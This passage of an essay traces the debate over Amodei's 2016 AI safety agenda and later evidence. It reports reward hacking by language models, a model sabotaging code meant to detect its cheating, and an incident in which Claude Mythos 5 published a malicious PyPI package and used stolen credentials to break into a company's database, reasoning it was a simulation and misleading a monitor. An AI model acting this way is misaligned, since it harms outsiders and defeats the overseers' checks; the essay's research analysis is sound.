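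Some of the differences are small. For example, when the fridge is nearly empty and a cooking robot has to decide whether to cook the cat, a robot that notices unsettled cases asks its owner whether cats are food, while one with cautious concepts assumes they aren't. The last row matters more, because deceiving the operators is central to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared. The simple systems in Amodei's first proposed experiments, such as a program that balances a pole on a cart, couldn't deceive anyone.

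Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave the argument its current form in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to overpower people, but the methods have to work on the first system that is strong enough. If they fail then, nobody can correct the mistake. The book compares this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but often can't repair after launch. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares and the host, Spencer Greenberg, discussed a further difficulty. Developers "grow" modern AI through training instead of crafting its parts, so they may not know what drives it has acquired.

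Some people with long experience inside AI laboratories now share part of this view. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026), he put the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at about 50% and called for a pause in development. The 50% is a rough estimate that reflects his belief that several basic disputes about AI safety are unresolved and will probably stay so until it is too late to change course.

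The theorists also have a problem, because their mathematical account of ideal reasoning has to apply to the machine that somebody eventually builds, and until then they have little to test it on. MIRI argued that the task would be much harder without such a theory, which may be true, but that doesn't mean anyone can produce one in time. Its second agenda was a sensible hedge because it addressed the case in which advanced AI arrived fairly soon and grew out of existing machine learning.

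### Amodei's case for testing

Amodei agreed with Bostrom about more than the paper's dismissive remarks on superintelligence might suggest. He told Baum that humanity might eventually face the extreme scenarios, and that he was glad someone was thinking about them. "My difference is more tactical," he said. His case has four premises:

1. Bostrom's scenarios are what happens when the five problems occur in a system more powerful than people.
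2. The same problems occur in systems that researchers can build now.
3. Researchers learn most by testing a suspected problem on a real system, revising the idea and testing again, which Amodei called the empirical feedback loop.
4. What they learn from weak systems will help with much stronger ones.

He supported the third by pointing to the record of science. A researcher who suspects a problem in an existing system may find that it has one part of the problem and not another, and then knows what to try next. Someone reasoning about a machine that doesn't exist never gets that correction. This also answers Ng, because it gives people worried about the far future something productive to do.

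Only the fourth premise is in dispute, and Amodei stated it as a hope. He said that work on present problems would "start to shed light" on the longer-term issues, and would be very relevant to them if researchers did it "in the right way". He didn't explain what the right way was, and Baum didn't ask him to.

Even if the first premise is right, and a robot closing its eyes and a superintelligence deceiving its overseers are both reward hacking, a fix for the robot might still fail on the superintelligence, because the robot isn't trying to defeat the fix. Amodei and his colleagues described one such case when they warned that a capable system might recognize a trip wire and cheat somewhere else. The feedback loop also requires people to be able to notice failures and survive them, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to lose both abilities.

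Even so, the argument can hold even if some lessons don't carry over from weak systems to strong ones. If a method can't stop a weak system from cheating, researchers have good reason not to trust it with a strong one. Success on a weak system is less informative, and Amodei's position is weakest when people treat such a success as a guarantee that the method will work on a strong one.

### How people received the paper

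Amodei told Baum that the reaction to the paper had been "extremely positive", more so than he had expected. He reported approval from the press, AI researchers and people worried about long-term risk. His best evidence was that Etzioni, a well-known critic of that last group, had said the right people were asking the right questions.

That is only half of Etzioni's comment. MIT Technology Review, which covered the paper on the day Google announced it, quotes the rest, "As for the right answers—time will tell." He endorsed the second premise, because he thought the scenarios were specific enough for real research, but he thought it was still unclear whether the experiments would be practically useful.

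MIRI's post supports Amodei's account of the long-term camp. In it, MIRI treats the paper as a neighboring project that overlaps a good deal with its own work, but keeps its own priorities. Amodei's list doesn't include scholars of AI's social effects. That October, Crawford and Calo discussed three common responses to AI's harms and cited a paper on interrupting AI systems safely, but not Amodei's paper. The omission is weak evidence of disapproval, though it suggests that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had done less to win over people with Crawford's concerns.

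Baum asked whether anyone had told Amodei to forget safety and just make AI more capable. Amodei said he had never met such a person. He said everyone agreed that someone should prevent unintended behavior, unfairness, economic harm and security failures. But it is easy to agree that somebody else should work on a problem, and people at the White House workshops had disagreed about which problems deserved attention first.

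### Baum's common cause

Baum thought people who disagreed about the future could still support the same work. On the podcast, he called Amodei's paper "the sort of clever solution that we need". As far as he could tell, both camps cared about AI's effects on society, and many AI researchers were simply unsure about "this superintelligence thing".

Five weeks later Baum (2016) turned this into a proposal in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He wanted AI researchers to make benefiting society a normal aim of their work, do more technical research on safety, and build closer links with government. His example compares a drone that attacks terrorists and also kills civilians with a future superintelligence that trades stocks and physically attacks people. Both machines cause side effects that their designers did not want.

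Baum's 2018 paper keeps the three proposals and adds a theory of the dispute between the camps, which he calls "presentists" and "futurists." He suggests replacing that division with one between "societalists," who want AI to benefit society, whether now or later, and "intellectualists," who want to build it for its own sake. He advises emphasizing near-term issues because they interest more people. He expects researchers who come to care about discrimination or self-driving cars to keep caring as AI advances, and some to begin thinking about future generations.

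Baum cites Amodei's paper and this interview to show that technical research can serve both camps. He reports that Amodei thought the problems mattered for both kinds of AI, which made the distinction between them "unnecessary." Amodei said that the paper focused on shorter-term issues, that he disagreed with the long-term camp about tactics, and that he hoped the work would carry over to longer-term issues, a hope Baum presents as a finding. Elsewhere in his own paper, Baum describes a view, reportedly common among researchers trying to build general AI, that such systems are qualitatively different from narrow ones. If they are right, some of the shared research may serve only the near term.

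Baum and Amodei also disagreed about engineers who ignore social issues, though neither pressed the point. Baum recalled that when he raised such issues as an engineer, his colleagues would say "Okay, that's nice. Now get back to work." He suspected that AI researchers likewise thought the matter was someone else's responsibility. Amodei had heard people say so and didn't much mind. He said that research depends on specialization, and that even a large fraction of the field could ignore the subject as long as enough others worked on it. He thought too few had been doing so a year earlier, but the number was rising, and he hoped that interesting results would attract more. Baum answered that researchers don't always move toward the topics that most need work. In his paper he goes further and argues that helping society is "everyone's responsibility". Amodei accepts that a speech researcher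 may leave the consequences to colleagues, but such a researcher is close to what Baum means by an intellectualist.

Baum had raised a harder policy question near the start of the podcast. If software causes harm that nobody intended, should the law hold the company or the programmers liable? Punishing them as if they had meant it seems wrong, yet they built a system that was almost bound to behave unpredictably. Baum immediately asked about the paper, and Amodei answered only that. Etzioni was more definite when he discussed banks that use AI to decide on loans: "Saying that my computer did it is not an excuse." Baum's two articles don't settle the question. He recommends bringing more AI experts into government and suggests writing policy in general terms so that it outlasts changes in technology. His example, a rule to choose the design "more beneficial to society", would last a long time,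 but a court couldn't use it to decide who should pay.

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone objected to the labels "near-term" and "long-term", arguing that they merge four separate matters: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects come and how long they last, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. Biased sentencing software is simple and its harm is well documented, but the effects could last for generations. Amodei wanted to experiment on simple systems partly because of what far more advanced ones might do, so his position is near-term in how advanced the AI is and arguably long-term in how extreme the effects are. Baum's "presentists" include both Ng, who saw no realistic path to dangerous AI, and Crawford, who objected to what courts and police were already doing with it. Evidence that superintelligence was close would undermine Ng's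 position but not Crawford's, because the software used on the defendants she wrote about would still need fixing.

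## What later evidence says about the disagreements

Amodei gave Baum no evidence that lessons from weak systems would help with strong ones, but he did promise experiments. In Conn's transcript, he calls the 2016 paper an agenda that its authors intend to follow with papers on "actual real systems". He was already doing this work at OpenAI and expected to keep collaborating with Google. The best-known result came out ten months later, and chatbot developers still use methods derived from it.

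### Learning what people prefer

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained game-playing programs and simulated robots without giving them an objective function. Amodei was one of the six authors, most of whom worked at OpenAI or DeepMind. In their method, a person watches two one- or two-second clips of the system's behavior and picks the better one. A separate neural network, the reward predictor, learns to score clips to match these choices. The system trains on the predicted scores by ordinary reinforcement learning, and people then compare clips of its new behavior.

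If the predictor gives the two clips total scores R₁ and R₂, it expects the person to prefer the first with probability

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Because people sometimes press the wrong button, the team also assumed that 10% of answers were random. That lowers the 73% to about 71% and keeps the prediction from exceeding 95%, however large the lead.

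This was a working attempt at scalable oversight. The 2016 agenda had suggested showing a system its reward on 10% of episodes, whereas here people judged less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. On eight simulated robotics tasks, a system trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. The method beat ordinary training on the driving game Enduro, where people rewarded any progress toward passing another car, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, which would cost only $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

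Their most striking demonstration was a one-legged simulated robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour. It isn't clear how anyone would write an objective function for a backflip, but people know one when they see it. (The authors did the judging for this one themselves. For most of the standard tasks they hired contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm.)

The experiment also produced a failure of the kind predicted in the agenda. When the team collected comparisons only at the start of training, the predictor learned only part of the goal. One system playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it sometimes kept the same volley going forever. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevented this, because they then covered the new behavior too. That remedy depends on the judge being able to see what is wrong, which may be harder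 with a confident wrong answer to a hard question than with an endless volley.

The move to language models took a few years. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites the main steps: a 2018 paper that added human demonstrations, a 2020 paper on summarizing text whose authors include Amodei and Christiano, and later work on training language models to follow instructions. With language models, people compare two written answers instead of two clips, but the weakness carried over. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) describe models that earn high predicted reward with incoherent or undesirable text, and they count the flattery of some recent OpenAI chat models as an example of the same problem.

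So Amodei's research program did produce a method that transferred from Atari to far more capable systems. He doesn't deserve all the credit, since researchers had been training simple systems on human ratings for years before 2016. Christiano and colleagues made this practical for deep neural networks, which is the sort of progress one would expect from testing on real systems.

### Old games, new players

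Çağatan and Zhao tested newer models on the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine tiny games that DeepMind researchers released in 2017 to study problems like those on Amodei's list. The player moves around a grid of squares. In some of the games a visible score stands for the objective function, while a hidden score measures what the designer really wanted. Çağatan and Zhao turned the grids into text and gave them to four language models, for 100 episodes each. The prompts listed the available moves but no goal or scoring rule. These are some of the average scores:

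| Game | Model | Visible score | Hidden score | Best possible hidden score (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 | 15 |
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 | 40 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 | 45 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 | 45 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.64 | 41.27 | 40 |

Tomato Watering is the clearest match with the 2016 discussion. The player can make dry tomatoes look watered without watering them, much like the robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing messes.

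Some of the other results are less damning than they look. In Absent Supervisor, all four models took a forbidden shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so they weren't taking advantage of its absence. The visible and hidden scores differ because the visible score leaves out the penalty when the supervisor is absent. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one scoring square instead of racing, but this was not much of a hack, since it earned less visible reward than the model that completed its laps. The missing instructions also affected the results. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96.

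One good result also turned out to be luck. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored almost perfectly on Safe Interruptibility, which tests whether a player lets itself be shut down, but its written reasoning shows that it mistook the shutdown square for an item to collect. A developer who looked only at the score would have concluded that the model accepted human control.

The second half of the study tested possible remedies. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible score. That score rose while the hidden one stayed flat or fell. The models were good enough at the start to find a decent strategy quickly, and they settled on it before discovering the safe one. Prompts that encouraged exploration didn't fix this, nor did finer-grained credit for individual moves or a bonus for varied behavior. These were small models in toy games, but fixes that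 fail there are unlikely to work on stronger models.

### Models that reason about their graders

The cleaning robot wasn't trying to defeat its designers' fixes, but OpenAI reports that partly trained versions of several leading models reason explicitly about what their grader will reward, without special prompting. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it changes its behavior to suit what it believes the grader rewards.

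Reward-seeking is hard to measure, because a model that pleases its grader may be trying to help. If researchers teach a model that its grader prefers one style of code and the model switches to that style, it may be seeking the reward, or it may have inferred that users like that style too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separates these explanations by training models on invented documents in which the grader favors one thing and the users or developers want another, then checking which side each model takes. The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a single training run that included no safety training, and found that the later versions sided more with the grader.

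This evidence comes from one run, and OpenAI's definition doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid being modified. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were mainly worried about the second kind. Still, anyone who hoped that more training would make reward hacking go away would have expected the opposite trend.

Learning to cheat can also lead a model to other misconduct. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks that the company had used in real training. The model also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained, and in 12% of trials it sabotaged code meant to detect cheating. Describing the cheating as acceptable in the training instructions did not stop it, but the other misconduct largely disappeared. It is hard to imagine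 anyone finding this remedy by theory alone, so the result supports Amodei's feedback loop.

### An accident on the real internet

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models broke into third parties' systems. Each case began as an exercise in which the model had to retrieve secret text from a fictional target. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

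The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. It used a disposable email address to open an account on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and uploaded three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model then used to get into a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

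In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. It has since withdrawn that interpretation. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with altered evidence. Clearer signs that it was on the real internet made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward whatever let it continue the task.

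The incident most resembles negative side effects, one of Amodei's five problems. The task rewarded finding the secret text without accounting for harm to other people's computers, just as the box-moving robot's task does not account for the vase. But the robot breaks the vase because it happens to be in the way, while Mythos 5 attacked strangers as a means of finishing its task. Distributional shift fits in part, because the model had instructions for a simulation but was acting in the real world. Amodei had hoped that a system in an unfamiliar situation would notice and become cautious. Mythos 5 did notice, but explained the evidence away. The incident also exposed an oversight problem. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the attack because the talk of simulation misled it too.

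What happened afterward looks much like the empirical feedback loop. Anthropic rebuilt the scenario as a test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the test was simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave in a real case. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

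The loop was slow, though, and it began with damage to outsiders. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed any sign of misconduct this severe. Amodei's method depends on researchers noticing a failure before it matters, but one of the four incidents, which happened in January 2026, went unnoticed until August because a first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed it.

There is strong evidence that the 2016 problems persisted, but weaker evidence that studying them early produced remedies. Preference learning succeeded but brought its own form of reward hacking, and other fixes have reduced failures without ending them. This favors Amodei over Ng, who doubted that anyone could do productive work on such risks. It does much less to settle the disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares, because no model tested so far could overpower its developers. A better test would take a safeguard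 that works on weak models, apply it unchanged to much stronger ones and count the failures. Even a good result wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the decisive test is too dangerous to run.

### Present harms and distant ones

Crawford complained that fear of superintelligence drew money and attention away from people whom AI was already harming. The AI ethics and AI safety research communities have both grown since then, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared their papers in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They took 1,770 ethics papers from that field's two main conferences, and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from laboratories and individual researchers. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harm, and the safety papers more with anticipated risks from what AI might become able to do. Researchers in both fields worried about transparency,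 reproducibility and weak governance.

That overlap supports what Conn noticed at the White House workshops, and Baum's hope for a common cause. It doesn't show whether one community grows at the other's expense. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treat competition for funding and public attention as background to their study, and their data are titles and abstracts, which don't show who received funding. AI safety also has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the two collections of papers come from different kinds of sources, which may explain some of the contrast between them.

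They also describe four ways in which the communities deal with each other: open confrontation, refusal to engage, polite coexistence and serious work on shared problems. Coexistence can mean that one group handles fairness and the other alignment, with nobody responsible for how the two interact. The 2016 paper did much the same when it left fairness, privacy and economic effects to others. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that problems belonging to both fields can go unaddressed. The pneumonia program that Crawford and Calo described is a plausible example.

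In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published a more direct test of crowding out, based on three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. This counts against the distraction argument as a claim about public opinion. But Crawford's version was also about money, and a grant spent on one risk can't be spent on another, even if people can worry about both. To settle that part, researchers would need funding records showing whether budgets for work on bias or privacy shrank where spending on catastrophic risk grew, or whether the new money came from other global risks, as Baum suggested.

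### Who does the work

On the podcast, Amodei hoped the field's "normal dynamics" would bring enough researchers into safety, with people leaving any topic that got too crowded. He admitted this might be too optimistic, and Baum doubted that researchers go where the need is greatest.

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that safety made up about 2% of AI research in the years up to 2022, although the amount of safety research was growing quickly. Nobody has established what the right share would be, so the figure can't settle the argument. But Baum's point was about which topics people choose, and the Claude incidents are a small example. Anthropic has many safety researchers, but before the incidents it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within its permitted scope.

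Amodei has since changed his mind about how much to leave to voluntary effort. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote in September that investing in risk prevention was not enough, and that companies must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that prevention can keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed in November with five principles for legislation on the most advanced models:

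1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training such a model or begin using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
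4. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help to build its successor.
5. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The first three would make the empirical feedback loop compulsory and let outsiders take part in it. The last two depart from Amodei's 2016 position, when he wanted more people working on safety and said nothing about slowing anyone else down. He now thinks the pace of progress is part of the problem, though he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

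Amodei's reasons have changed as well. The "normal dynamics" of 2016 were about individual researchers choosing topics. He still believes in a version of this for companies, which he calls the "Race to the Top". For example, he asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says those firms then take more interest in those practices. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes his warning that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since one defecting company is enough to endanger the public. Having more safety researchers wouldn't remove that danger if they all worked for the careful companies. Amodei has therefore moved toward Baum, who wanted closer links with government in 2016, but for a reason Baum didn't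 give on the podcast.

Amodei also runs one of the companies the law would cover, and he acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking rules that suit itself. Anthropic's voluntary steps are smaller than what he proposes. He suggests a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days. It has also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work.

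Congress may not act in time to matter. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares it to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Crawford might object to the plan for a different reason. Its mandatory tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security, but not sentencing software.
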